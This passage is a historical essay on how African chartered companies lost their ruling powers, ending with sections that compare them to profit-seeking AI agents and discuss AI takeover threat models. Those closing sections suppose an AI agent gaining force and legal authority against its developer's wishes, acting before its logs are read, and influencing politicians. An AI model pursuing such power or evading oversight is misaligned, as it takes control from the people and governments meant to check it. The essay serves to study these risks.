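| German East Africa Company, 1891 | German Empire | 600,000 marks a year from customs | land claims, coinage and banking rights |
| Imperial British East Africa Company, 1895 | Britain | £250,000 | nothing of importance |
| Royal Niger Company, 1900 | Britain | £865,000 | trading stations, wharves, half of some mineral royalties |
| Leopold II, 1908 | Belgium | 95.5 million francs for him and his building works | his private investments |
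| British South Africa Company, 1923–24 | white settlers in the south, Britain in the north | £3,750,000 | mineral rights, railway shares |

### One payment, two companies

After the coastal revolt, the German East Africa Company could not govern without the Empire's soldiers, and in November 1890 it agreed to hand over the government to the Empire. The sultan of Zanzibar gave up the coast he had leased to the company in return for 4 million marks, or £200,000. The company borrowed this money and more from investors. The Empire promised the company 600,000 marks a year from the colony's customs to repay the loan, so taxes on East Africa's trade paid for Germany's purchase of the coast. The company no longer had to pay for an administration, but it kept a first claim to ownerless land in much of the colony and the right to mint coins and open a bank.

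The sultan's £200,000 then helped buy out the other East African company. By 1895 Mackinnon's company had left Uganda and had almost no money. It surrendered its charter and its lease of the Kenyan coast for £250,000. The British Treasury contributed £50,000, and the rest came from Zanzibar, which had invested the German payment in London. Britain took over the coast and paid the sultan £17,000 a year, £11,000 as rent and £6,000 as interest on the money he had given up. He remained sovereign of the coast in name.

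### £865,000 for the Niger

George Goldie's company was still profitable when it lost its charter, but it could not defend its territory against France. In 1897 French troops moved into Borgu, a country west of the Niger that the company claimed by treaty. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, raised an imperial army, the West African Frontier Force, under Frederick Lugard. Chamberlain was willing to risk war over Borgu, and the French conceded the most important points in a convention of June 1898.

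Ministers had decided to revoke the charter before serious negotiations with France began, though the travel writer Mary Kingsley, a friend of Goldie's, complained that the French had "secured Goldie's head on a charger". The ministers had also promised Goldie compensation, because they needed his help to get the Frontier Force into his territory.

The company governed for another eighteen months but had no reason to spend money on governing. Goldie moved staff and steamers into trade and left much of the fighting to the Frontier Force. Trading profits rose from £68,555 in 1897 to £94,531 in 1898. Relations between company and government officials were dreadful. The company's senior agent, Watts, posted pickets to stop Africans from selling food to British soldiers. When the emir of Ilorin had a British officer's interpreter beaten, Goldie defended the emir. The officer complained to a friend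 in the Colonial Office that he had to endure such insults "to please a rotten, cheating trading company".

Some of the delay came from the French parliament, which was slow to ratify the convention, and some from a lack of office space. The Colonial Office needed another room to run the new territory, but the Foreign Office refused to lease it one next door or allow a hole in the wall.

The £865,000 had four parts:

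- £300,000 for the company's losses on government since 1886;
- £300,000 to take over a debt of £250,000, which the government could redeem at £120 for every £100;
- £150,000 for its treaty, land and mineral rights and the disruption to its business;
- £115,000 for steamers, stores and war materials.

The debt represented the treaty costs that officials had let Goldie claim without inspecting his books. He had distributed the stock to his own shareholders. The company also received half the royalties on minerals from a large part of the north for 99 years.

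John Dillon, an Irish MP, attacked these terms in the Commons. He said Britain was paying £115,000 for part of the company's property in Nigeria, although the company's balance sheet valued all of that property at £113,282. He called the losses on government "a bogus deficit", with some justification, since the losses depended on how Goldie had divided the joint costs. Dillon also warned that the House might one day have to pay millions to cover the administrative losses of Rhodes's company.

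Chamberlain owned shares in the Niger Company, so he left Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the chancellor, to defend the bill. Hicks Beach said that Britain would not have had these territories without the company. The bill passed by 181 votes to 81.

If the company had closed down and divided its assets, shareholders would have received about £3 for every £1 they had paid in. Instead it carried on trading and kept its monopoly in practice for several years. The Liverpool merchant John Holt explained in 1902 how it did this. The company already owned the best trading sites and had imported large stocks before the new government could tax them. New rivals could not buy land from Africans and had to lease it from the government on short terms at high rents, and they might lose their buildings when they left. Part of the large sum Britain had spent to open the river helped the company renew its equipment.

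On 1 January 1900 British officers at Lokoja lowered the company's flag and raised the Union Jack. The company had assigned its treaties to the Crown along with its other assets, so the chiefs who had signed them came under the Crown without being consulted. Lugard, now high commissioner of Northern Nigeria, conquered the emirates that Goldie had left alone.

### Belgium buys the Congo

Leopold lost the Congo because of a campaign that began with shipping records. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that its ships carried rubber and ivory out of the Congo but took little in except guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who gathered the rubber. In 1904 the British consul Roger Casement published a report on atrocities there, and he and Morel helped found the Congo Reform Association. Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry, expecting it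 to clear him, but it confirmed much of what Casement had found.

Most governments would accept only annexation by Belgium, and Leopold bargained over it for two years. He tried to keep his crown domain, whose profits paid for palaces and monuments in Belgium, and gave it up only in March 1908. Belgium took over 110 million francs of the Congo's debts and promised 45.5 million to finish his building projects. It also granted him 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices for the Congo, and charged this to the colony. The Congolese had no part in the negotiations. Belgium kept many of Leopold's officials, and the Force Publique went on policing the country.

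### Contracts that ran out

France ended its concession system more slowly because cancelling the concessions would have meant compensating the companies. From 1910 the government persuaded several companies to exchange their vast territories for smaller ones or for a monopoly on rubber alone. The Compagnie Forestière Sangha-Oubangui, which André Gide attacked in 1927, kept such a monopoly until 1935. France continued to rule the territories after the companies left.

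A military government took power in Lisbon in 1926 and wanted control of the whole colony of Mozambique. It let the Niassa Company's charter expire in 1929, despite Britain's earlier efforts to prolong it. The Mozambique Company governed its territory until its fifty-year charter expired in 1942, then carried on as an ordinary business. Forced labour and compulsory cotton growing continued in both territories under Portuguese officials.

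### The settlers' challenge in Rhodesia

Shareholders in the British South Africa Company had been waiting for a dividend since 1890, and the directors told them that land would eventually provide it. The company claimed all the land in Southern Rhodesia that it had not granted to others. Elected settlers on the colony's Legislative Council had questioned this claim since 1902.

The company started the decisive quarrel in 1913 by proposing a scheme to make it easier for new settlers to get farms, with clauses that would have recognised it as sole owner of the ungranted land. The settlers replied that the company held the land only as a trustee for the Crown. Rönnbäck and Broberg (2022), in *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy*, found that the directors had not foreseen this reaction and could not agree on a response. Some wanted to settle the matter in court. Others thought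 it safer to leave the claim vague and avoid provoking the British government.

While they argued, the Colonial Office announced in January 1914 that it would refer the question to the Privy Council. The company's charter was up for review that year, and the settlers elected a majority that favoured keeping company rule for the time being. The government extended the charter by ten years.

The case took more than four years. Papers Past's *Important Judgment*, a New Zealand newspaper report, put the disputed land at forty or fifty million acres. The land included the African reserves, the company's ranches and unsettled country. The company could sell the land in the meantime. According to Hansard (1917), an MP asked about the sale of 80,000 acres near Umtali, and the colonial secretary, Walter Long, replied that he saw no reason to doubt the company's power to dispose of such land.

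### Conquest on behalf of the Crown

The company, the settlers, the Crown and the African population each had lawyers before the Privy Council. Even some of the company's directors thought its title looked weak. The Lippert concession had allowed its holder to grant farms to others, which was not the same as owning the country. However, a government legal opinion, preserved by the Public Record Office, had warned that the company might establish a title by occupation instead.

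Lord Sumner delivered the Privy Council's ruling on 29 July 1918. Its central principle, as printed in *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919), was that a British chartered company conquers on behalf of the Crown. The war of 1893 had therefore made the Crown the owner of Lobengula's country. The Crown did not need to proclaim an annexation, since it had shown its intention by issuing Orders in Council on the land and its administration. Sumner dismissed as "fanciful" the argument that there had been no conquest because the company had merely restored order and taken the place Lobengula had left. He pointed out that the white forces had fought three battles.

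The company did win one valuable right, which was to recover the money of its own that it had spent governing as the Crown's agent. The Spectator (1918) explained that the company could repay itself from land sales as long as it governed.

The Africans' claim failed completely. Their lawyers, Leslie Scott and Stuart Bevan, could not persuade the judges that Lobengula's former subjects still owned land they had never sold. The Privy Council accepted that Britain had recognised Lobengula as an independent king, and treated him as enough of a sovereign for Britain to acquire his country by defeating him. But it considered his subjects' individual rights "very doubtful", and Sumner said there was "a great gulf fixed" between their ideas of law and British ones. The judges would not accept that Lobengula's people had property rights which survived the defeat.

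Sumner also largely adopted the company's account of the war. He described Ndebele soldiers threatening the white settlers at Fort Victoria and called negotiations with Lobengula useless. He did not mention that Lobengula had ordered his men to leave the whites alone, or that the high commissioner had turned back Lobengula's peace envoys. The Spectator predicted that the judgment would become "the authoritative history of the founding of Rhodesia".

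Two years later, an MP asked about a letter in which Lippert had told the high commissioner that Lobengula claimed to have kept his sovereign rights over the land. Leo Amery, a Colonial Office minister, had seen the letter and replied that it made no difference, because the Privy Council had taken the same view of the concession (Hansard 1920). This was true for the company, but the land had gone to the Crown, not to Lobengula's heirs. Lobengula's son Nyamanda had petitioned George V in 1919 to return the ungranted land to the Ndebele royal family, in trust for their people, but the government refused.

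### Why the company wanted to stop ruling

In April 1918, three months before the judgment, the directors' executive committee wrote in a secret memorandum that the company would benefit from governing "for as long as possible". Governing cost money, but it protected the company's businesses from unsympathetic officials and confiscation. Once the directors knew they could not sell the land for their own profit, several wanted to leave. At the 1919 shareholders' meeting, the board said it had no wish to prolong its rule if Rhodesians were ready to govern themselves.

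Two weeks after the ruling, the company presented a preliminary claim for nearly £8 million in past deficits. The government appointed a commission under Lord Cave, a senior judge, to determine how much the company could recover, and both sides agreed to accept its decision. The company's representatives found the commission "exceedingly friendly" at first. But the commission looked for land that the company had sold below its market price and deducted the discounts from the deficits, so the huge estates the company had handed out in the 1890s now reduced its claim.

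In January 1921 Cave awarded the company £4,435,225, a little over half of what it had claimed. The company would receive the money only when its rule ended, and the award carried no interest, so it was now losing money by staying in power. At an interest rate of 5%, each year of waiting would have cost it about £220,000.

The directors negotiated with two possible successors at once. In 1917 one director, Baron d'Erlanger, secretly approached the Union of South Africa, which had the money to buy the company's assets and wanted to expand northwards. Many settlers preferred to govern themselves within the British Empire. The directors feared that a settlers' government would attack the company's mineral rights and railways, so they asked the Colonial Office to guarantee them. Lord Milner's officials thought special protection unjustified, but Winston Churchill, who succeeded Milner in 1921,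 was more sympathetic. One director had expected that Churchill might "serve our turn better than Milner".

By July 1922 the Union of South Africa had offered the British South Africa Company £6,215,000 for its land and railway rights in Southern Rhodesia. The company would keep its mineral rights. Its directors recommended joining the Union, but on 27 October the colony's voters, almost all of them white, chose self-government by 8,774 votes to 5,989.

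The British government then offered £3,750,000 in place of the Cave award. This was £685,000 less than Cave had awarded, but the company would get it on the day self-government began. Britain would also take over Northern Rhodesia and recognise the company as owner of all the minerals there. The shareholders complained but accepted. Southern Rhodesia became self-governing on 1 October 1923, and Britain took over Northern Rhodesia the following April.

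Rhodes had promised shareholders that Rhodesia's inhabitants would repay the company, but Sir Robert Reid had predicted that the British taxpayer would. Both were partly right. Southern Rhodesia's new government contributed £2 million towards the settlement and acquired the ungranted land, which it later divided between white and African areas. Through this government, white farmers and miners ruled the Ndebele and Shona without the company.

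Historians had usually written that the company fought the end of its rule until the last moment. Rönnbäck and Broberg argue that the company changed its mind after 1918 and wanted to stop governing. German bombing destroyed most of the company's archive, so they relied on 1,222 newspaper articles and the private papers of Philip Lyttelton Gell, a director who chaired the company from 1917 to 1920. Gell's papers may have gaps, but they contain letters and confidential memoranda from many of his colleagues, and the share price supports the two historians' account. The older view is still right that the company opposed the settlers' victory in 1922, because it hoped to sell to the Union before it stopped governing.

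The company declared its first dividend in June 1924, eight months after it gave up Southern Rhodesia. Its shares doubled in value within a year of the end of company rule.

### Forty more years of minerals

In Southern Rhodesia the company kept its mineral rights until 1933, when the settlers' government bought them for £2 million. Its rights in Northern Rhodesia became far more valuable after large-scale copper mining began there in the late 1920s. The company collected royalties from the Copperbelt without operating any mines.

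The company claimed the copper under defective treaties with African rulers. *Regulatory capture in the British Empire* (Rönnbäck and Ngoma, 2025) compares its claims in Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland. In some places the company could not produce a treaty with the right ruler. Its most important document in Northern Rhodesia came from Lewanika, king of the Lozi in the west, but the company claimed that it covered parts of the Copperbelt where he had no authority. Other chiefs could not read what they had signed, and the company had deceived some of them.

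According to *Regulatory capture in the British Empire*, a research summary from the African Economic History Network, British officials called the British South Africa Company's claims "dubious" in internal documents but helped to make them legitimate. They feared that exposing a huge land grab would damage British authority throughout the Empire. Mining companies had also invested enormous sums on the assumption that the company could grant them valid rights. In Nyasaland, officials worried that the company would demand back the taxes it had paid on land it did not own.

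Rönnbäck and Ngoma call this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve a private interest at the public's expense. The term fits the outcome, since Africans lost royalties to a company with no good title, but it fits the officials' motives less well. They had their own reasons to avoid a scandal, and the longer Britain recognised the claims, the harder it would have been to admit that they were bad.

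White settlers in Northern Rhodesia also resented the royalties, and by the late 1940s their representatives were threatening heavy taxes or confiscation. Under a compromise in 1950, the company gave the colony's government 20% of its net mineral revenue and promised to hand over its mineral rights in 1986 (Ngoma 2024, *Disentangling Empire and Decolonisation*). In return, Britain guaranteed the company's rights until then.

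That guarantee was worth little once Africans were about to take power. By 1964 Kenneth Kaunda led the government of Northern Rhodesia, which was preparing for independence as Zambia. The company asked £43 million for its rights. It had supported white minority parties, and it still relied on ministers in London to defend its interests. Time's *Africa Relic of Empire* reported that the company had earned $18 million from copper royalties the previous year and had hoped for as much as $740 million more by 1986. When talks in London failed, the finance minister, Arthur Wina, flew home and threatened to cancel the rights after independence.

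Four hours before independence on 24 October, the company settled for £4 million (about $11 million), less than a single year's royalties. Britain and the new government each paid half. Ngoma (2026), in *Black power vs. white capital*, argues that the dispute was about the legitimacy of colonial property rights as well as their price. Wina's threat would have lowered the price anyway, but the company's bad title made the threat much harder to resist. The minerals passed to Kaunda's elected government, and Lewanika's old kingdom became a province of Zambia.

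## How private the conquests were

The British South Africa Company's shareholders paid for 34 years of government and two wars before they received a dividend. Shareholders in George Goldie's company on the Niger received one every year from 1888, but that company kept its territory for less than half as long. The table compares seven rulers and leaves out the French Congo's concession companies, which had no formal power to govern and fought no campaigns of conquest.

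| Ruler | Years of rule | Capital | Own force in main campaign | State forces | Dividends during rule | Payment on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold II | 23 | own fortune, bonds, Belgian loans | up to 10,000 (1892–94) | none | no shareholders, but large personal profits | 95.5 million francs |
| German East Africa Company | 6 | about £150,000 (disputed) | very few (1888–89) | cruiser squadron, Wissmann's 950 men | none known | £30,000 a year from customs |
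| Royal Niger Company | 13 | £493,680 | 543 (1897) | none at Bida; navy at Brass; Frontier Force against France | 2.5–9% a year from 1888 | £865,000 |
| Imperial British East Africa Company | 7 | about £250,000 at the start | small garrison and Protestant allies (1892) | none at Mengo | none known | £250,000 |
| British South Africa Company | 34 | £2 million in 1893, half of it in shares issued for the Rudd Concession | 672 whites, about 1,055 Shona (1893) | border police in 1893; imperial troops in 1896–97 | none | £3,750,000 |
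| Mozambique Company | 51 | unclear | about 200 police (1911) | unclear | 7.5% in 1897; some later ones unearned | charter expired |
| Niassa Company | 38 | unclear | 400, defeated at Palma | troops from Nyasaland in 1912 | none known | charter expired |

### First wars and revolts

Three of these rulers won a first war without troops from a European government. Goldie took Bida, Leopold's Force Publique beat the Swahili-Arab traders, and Frederick Lugard's garrison and its Protestant allies won at Mengo. The British South Africa Company nearly did the same in 1893, but British border police kept some of Lobengula's regiments away from its columns.

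These private armies depended on African soldiers. Africans made up 94% of Goldie's fighting force at Bida and about 60% of the columns that marched on Bulawayo.

Revolts were much harder for a company to survive. Only Leopold put them down without another state's troops, and he had thousands of soldiers. Goldie needed the Royal Navy against Brass in 1895. According to Zimfieldguide's *The British South Africa Company*, gunboats and the navy had also backed his police against a rising in 1886, the year of the charter. The German company lost almost the whole coast to rebels, and Rhodes's company needed the help of imperial troops in 1896.

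A company could choose when to start a war of conquest, so it could gather its guns in one place and attack while its enemy was divided, as Nupe was in 1897. But rebels could wait until the company was weak. Companies often were, because soldiers cost money in peacetime without bringing any in.

The navy also helped British merchants where no company governed. King Jaja of Opobo, in the Oil Rivers, shipped his own palm oil to Britain until the British lured him onto a warship and exiled him to Saint Vincent, as Zimfieldguide describes. Goldie might therefore have had the navy's help at Brass even without a charter.

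### Who made money

Goldie's company became profitable after it received its charter. In 1885 it lost nearly £40,000 and paid no dividend. In July 1886 its chairman, Lord Aberdare, told shareholders that the company now had the power to pay Africans less for their produce and would use it. Between 1887 and 1890 its gross trading profit rose from £46,765 to £66,363, or from 14% to almost 20% of a steady turnover of about £340,000.

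Aberdare claimed that the company had only followed falling prices in Britain. If so, its margin should have stayed roughly the same, unless it had also found large savings elsewhere.

From 1889 the shareholders also received an extra 1.5% a year on their capital, as interest on the company's treaty costs.

In most other cases, the winners were insiders such as Leopold, Rhodes's partners and Albert Ochs. Chitofiri concludes that before 1923 only speculators gained financially from the British South Africa Company.

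Rönnbäck and Broberg (2019), in *Capital and Colonialism*, measured what investors could earn by buying shares on the market. They drew mainly on a financial periodical, the *Investor's Monthly Manual*, to build a database of companies that operated in Africa and traded on the London Stock Exchange between 1869 and 1969. The work was part of the University of Gothenburg's *Imperial Profits* project, which compared African shares with a British investor's other options, such as Swedish railways or Australian gold mines.

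The two economic historians calculated total return, which combines dividends with changes in the share price. Someone who bought a British South Africa Company share for £8 in 1895 and sold it for ten shillings in October 1921 would have lost 94% of the money, or about 10% a year. Even a buyer who had paid the face value of £1 would have lost half. Their later article, *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy*, describes the company as a terrible investment during its rule. The company then produced very high returns, after inflation, for more than forty years.

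Across Africa, returns were only slightly higher than elsewhere in the world, and the shares were somewhat riskier than British ones. In some regions, investors earned nothing extra for taking the risk. These results are a problem for the Marxist theory that colonies gave European capital "super-profits". Rönnbäck and Broberg also tested whether policies and institutions such as chartered companies, settler rule and the British occupation of Egypt had raised returns. Some had a temporary effect, but none raised the average return over the whole period.

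African mines did pay better than comparable mines elsewhere. Rich ore may explain part of the difference, and cheap African labour another part.

There were only a few chartered companies to test, and the British South Africa Company was so large that its poor results could outweigh the others. The London data also exclude Leopold's personal gains. An average return also cannot show how profits were divided between founders and later buyers. Rönnbäck and Broberg examined this division separately for Rand Mines, a South African gold company, and found that access to inside positions helped explain why some investors did much better than others. Rhodes's partners had a similar advantage because they received their shares before the public could buy any.

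### Why the East India companies lasted longer

Phillips and Sharman argue that the African companies tried to revive an institution that European states had become strong enough to do without. By the late nineteenth century, governments chose many of their colonial officials by examination rather than patronage. Their navies had suppressed most piracy, so merchants no longer needed warships of their own.

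Phillips and Sharman add in *Outsourcing Empire*, a book published the same year, that governments wanted the new companies' money but would not give them the old companies' freedom to govern, make war and conduct diplomacy. According to their article, the German and British companies in East Africa quickly collapsed and became part of formal empires, while the British South Africa Company and the Niassa Company "lingered on as loss-making failures".

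The argument about stronger states fits the Portuguese companies best. Portugal was the weakest of the home governments, and its companies ruled longest. They lost their territories only after a more determined government took power in Lisbon in 1926. Germany, which could raise an army for East Africa within months, replaced its company after six years. Despite their long rule, the Portuguese companies never supplied the capital that their territories needed, as Vail points out.

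Goldie's company is a partial exception because it made money, so losses cannot explain why it stopped governing. But its fate supports the argument about stronger states. France sent regular soldiers into land the company claimed, and only another government could stop them.

The British South Africa Company is a bigger problem for the theory. Britain could have replaced it at any time, but chose not to because the company's shareholders were covering its costs. The company conquered one country, governed two and kept their mineral rights when it left, although the shareholders' investment is fairly described as a "loss-making failure". In his foreword to Paci's book, Tagliaferri treats the company as the most important episode in a brief revival of the company-state.

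The claim that governments closely supervised the companies is the least convincing part of the explanation. Ministers had many powers over the British companies but seldom used them, and Goldie built a monopoly even though his charter prohibited it. The African companies also had about as much freedom to fight as the Hudson's Bay Company, which England chartered in 1670 to trade furs in North America. That company could make war on indigenous peoples but needed permission to attack Europeans. Goldie and Rhodes worked within similar limits until the Jameson Raid, when Rhodes's men attacked a state ruled by people of European descent.

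The East India companies also lasted unusually long, which makes them a demanding standard. Most chartered companies lasted no more than a generation or two, according to the encyclopedia article *Chartered Companies, Africa*. By that measure, 34 years in Rhodesia was quite normal. The first Dutch West India Company, which traded on both sides of the Atlantic, survived for 53 years before debts from its wars ruined it.

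Phillips and Sharman argue that the older companies declined once the cost of governing land exceeded the profits of trade, which may explain the African failures better. Most of the African companies took on a large territory before they had any trade to pay for it. Goldie, by contrast, already controlled the Niger's palm oil, and he left most of the interior to its own rulers.

### Money, command and legal authority

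People can mean three things when they call a conquest private. The first is private funding, where investors paid for the conquest and would bear the loss if it failed. The second is private command, where a company's own managers decided to fight and gave the orders. The third is private legal authority, where the right to rule did not come from a European government that could take it back.

| Ruler | Money | Command | Legal authority |
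|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold II | private at first, then partly Belgian | private | his own, once other states recognised it |
| German East Africa Company | private and Prussian, then German taxpayers | private until the revolt, then a government commissioner | the emperor and the sultan of Zanzibar |
| Royal Niger Company | private | private at Bida, state at Brass and against France | African treaties, under a charter the Crown could revoke |
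| Imperial British East Africa Company | shareholders and mission donors, then briefly the state | private | the sultan of Zanzibar, a treaty with Mwanga, and the Crown |
| British South Africa Company | private | private in 1893, largely state in 1896–97 | the Crown |
| Mozambique and Niassa companies | mostly foreign shareholders | private but weak | Portugal |
| French Congo companies | private | armed agents, alongside the colony's guards | France |

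The conquests were most private in their funding. Rhodes's shareholders paid even for suppressing the risings of 1896–97. But governments later covered some of the investors' losses. Britain paid Goldie's company 1.75 times its paid-up capital, although its charter had not provided for compensation. Rhodes's company got less than half of the nearly £8 million it claimed for its deficits.

Private command mattered most just before a war began. In 1893 Jameson and Rhodes could prepare an invasion and supply the reports that seemed to justify it. In Uganda, Lugard armed one side months before ministers had a reliable account of the battle. Governments took command later, when a company was losing or when another European power was involved.

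Legal authority was the least private part of the conquests. Private interests largely funded and commanded the 1893 war against the Ndebele, but the Privy Council ruled that the British South Africa Company had conquered on behalf of the Crown. Even the company's later copper royalties depended on Britain recognizing its doubtful claims.

Leopold came closest to private rule in all three senses. But he needed Belgian loans and recognition from other states, and when most of those states insisted that Belgium annex the Congo, he could only bargain over the price.

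## What the African companies show about profit-seeking AI

George Goldie's firm was already trading on the Niger when it acquired courts, soldiers and customs duties, and it used them to keep competitors away. Something similar could happen with a profit-seeking AI agent, an AI system that acts on its own over long periods to earn money. The agent might acquire force, tax income and legal authority because these protect its profits, even if neither it nor its developer aimed for political power at the start.

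Goldie's company and the English East India Company fit this analogy best, since both traded first and governed later. Leopold, Carl Peters and Rhodes fit it less well. They set out to acquire territory before they had any business there to protect, so their careers are poor evidence that the pursuit of profit alone leads to government.

### Developers and agents

An AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is a company run by people. If a developer gained power over a government, the company's directors or chief executive would hold that power. The software itself would make the decisions if an AI agent gained power, perhaps against its developer's wishes. The developer would then be in much the same position as the British South Africa Company's directors in London, who depended on Jameson for news of Mashonaland.

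Most comparisons between AI and company rule concern developers. *The Invisible Charter* likens AI laboratories to the East India Company, arguing that countries that rely on systems they cannot inspect or replace will end up letting the laboratories set their rules. The political scientist Allison Stanger similarly argues, in an essay summarised in StratNews Global's *India’s Second Colonization*, that technology firms are taking over government functions in information, infrastructure and money. Singh and Reuel, in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to treating states and AI firms purely as rivals, because each can strengthen the other as well as weaken it. Goldie and the Foreign Office had that kind of relationship for most of the charter's life.

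The essay *Could a company overpower nations?*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, explains how a developer might become more powerful than a state without a charter. Governments will need AI to defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking, fraud and drone attacks. The leading developers are now a few months apart, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, that lead could become an enormous gap in ability. The police and the army might then depend on one company, whose AI might obey the company's chief executive rather than the law. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to design weapons.

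The essay proposes two remedies. Developers would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly changing this. A third party would check that they complied. Goldie's charter provided for no such third party.

Planned Obsolescence also briefly considers agents, suggesting that AI systems running rival armies might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as a new kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. They base this on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans, and leave aside whether the systems are conscious or deserve rights.

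### Conquistadors and Clive

The argument that conquest can teach us about AI agents draws mainly on an earlier period. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) responded to the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. He pointed out that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and overthrew an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

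Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have done the same. The Spaniards also had experience of conquest, which made them better at choosing allies and judging when they could break a promise. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Kokotajlo therefore imagines an AI takeover as a war between groups of people, in which the winners have AI advisers that gradually become the real rulers.

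Readers objected that smallpox and other diseases explained much of the conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. He briefly limited his claim to times of chaos, then dropped the limit after reading three histories of the conquests. Other readers thought he had underestimated the Spaniards' horses and steel. He had warned from the start that he was not a historian and that a few cases could not prove anything about AI.

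One reader suggested Robert Clive of the East India Company. Before the battle of Plassey in 1757, Clive persuaded Mir Jafar, who commanded the ruler of Bengal's army, to change sides. The victory brought the company £2,500,000 and Clive £234,000, and the company later obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Clive is closer to the analogy than Cortés because he worked for a business with shareholders that ended up with tax income.

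The African companies are weaker evidence than the conquistadors for Kokotajlo's main claim, that a small advantage can be enough, because Maxim guns were a large advantage. The companies do support his point about allies and divided enemies. Goldie exploited the Kede rebellion against Nupe, and Lugard won at Mengo by arming one Christian party against another.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Planned Obsolescence mentions the African companies. Fair Observer's *Corporate Power* (2025) compares the British South Africa Company with today's AI firms, but it does so to contrast Rhodes's army and territory with the firms' few employees and mostly intangible assets. Applying the African cases to an AI agent that gains power by making money is therefore an inference from the history that none of these writers has defended.

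### A Dutch company in an Argentine bill

The closest public debate concerns the Dutch East India Company. In June 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a new legal category, the "non-human corporation". According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, AI agents or robots would run these companies, which could have human shareholders but would not need them. Milei cited the Dutch company's founding in 1602 as a precedent for using limited liability to make new kinds of business possible.

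The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that AI-run companies could own assets, hire people and donate to political campaigns, according to AI Directory's summary of his column. He warned that an "AI state" might be a successor to the Dutch "company state" in Indonesia. According to La Nación (2026), people felt the effects of the Dutch innovation most sharply in Jayakarta, which the company captured and burned in 1619. The company built its colonial capital, Batavia, on the site. The Next Web (2026) reports that Harari warned Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia".

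In his official answer, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), Milei argued that the state was responsible for the Dutch company's abuse because it had delegated sovereign powers to the company. He argued that an AI-run company would be an ordinary company under the law, so a court could seize its assets or dissolve it, and that competitors would limit its power.

Milei is right that state backing mattered. Even Leopold needed other governments to recognise his association. But legal limits did not keep the companies within their original powers. Goldie, for example, built a monopoly that his charter prohibited. Delegated powers can also become harder to take back. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) draws on records of 16,740 meetings of the English East India Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. As the company grew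 through wars, it increasingly claimed authority beyond what Crown and Parliament had delegated.

Harari and Milei also disagree about how an AI-run company would behave when it was failing. Harari thinks it might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would end its existence. Milei expects the same threat to make it cautious and law-abiding. The African companies provide examples of both responses. If Phimister is right, Rhodes's company invaded Lobengula's kingdom to rescue its finances, whereas Mackinnon's asked to leave Uganda. One difference was that Rhodes could sell investors the prospect of gold in the country he meant to conquer, and Mackinnon had nothing comparable to offer.

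### Weak companies and lasting harm

The history also gives a reason to worry less. Most of the companies relied on their home governments in a crisis, and all of them eventually lost their power to govern. If an AI agent's power were as fragile, a government might be able to take it away before the agent became a serious danger.

But even a short-lived company could do great damage. The German East Africa Company governed the coast for only days before the revolt began. Lowes and Montero could still measure the harm from Leopold's rubber companies a century later.

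A company's weakness could make its effects more permanent by drawing in a stronger government, as happened with Mackinnon's company in Uganda. Ending a charter did not undo the conquest, and power over Lobengula's people passed from the company to white settlers.

These cases show that an organisation can do lasting harm without holding power for long. They are less useful for judging whether an AI agent could gain power. A government would also need a reason to take over what a failing agent had built. Britain wanted Uganda because of the Nile. A government might similarly want to take over an AI-run business that handled its tax collection or air defences, but probably not a chain of shops.

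### Staff, speed and copies

The companies needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Some of Leopold's soldiers mutinied. The Niger company's chief justice resigned and contradicted its account of a shooting. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and economies have served human interests partly because they depend on human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI did this work, people would lose that leverage, even if no AI system had planned to take power.

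This safeguard did little for Africans under company rule. The Congo rubber companies, for example, avoided it by hiring sentries from other districts. But it had some value. The campaign that forced Leopold to give up his colony began with E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk who noticed what the Congo steamers carried. If a company's AI agents kept all its shipping records, it would have no clerk to notice such things.

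*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow change across a whole society, while Goldie and Rhodes were individuals with plans. The paper therefore supports the worry about losing human staff better than it supports the idea of a single agent taking over a country.

Distance gave company men much of their freedom. Ministers in London waited months for a reliable report of Lugard's battle at Mengo. An AI developer can record what its agent does as it happens, so it should be harder for the agent to act unseen, but the agent can take thousands of steps before anybody reads the record. Fast communication also helps only if the information is true. In 1893, Jameson used the telegraph to report an enemy army that did not exist.

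A shortage of men held the companies back, and copying would remove that limit for an AI developer. Rhodes's company had to dismiss most of its police to save money, and it could not be strong everywhere at once. A developer can run as many copies of an AI model as its computers can handle. It would not have to recruit them abroad, as with Lugard's Sudanese soldiers, or train them one by one. But the copies would all have the same faults, so a trick that fooled one might fool the rest.

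The companies also attacked societies that were weaker than the European states behind them. An AI agent in the United States or Britain would start inside a strong state and have to overcome it. No African company overthrew its own home government, and Rhodes's raid on the Transvaal failed within days.

The companies were good at influencing governments. Leopold misled American politicians, Rhodes gave useful people cheap shares, and Libert Oury reportedly paid politicians in Lisbon. For an AI agent in a powerful country, these methods are a more relevant precedent than the battle of Bida. An agent that wanted only money and could write persuasively could try them without an army.

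### AI agents running businesses

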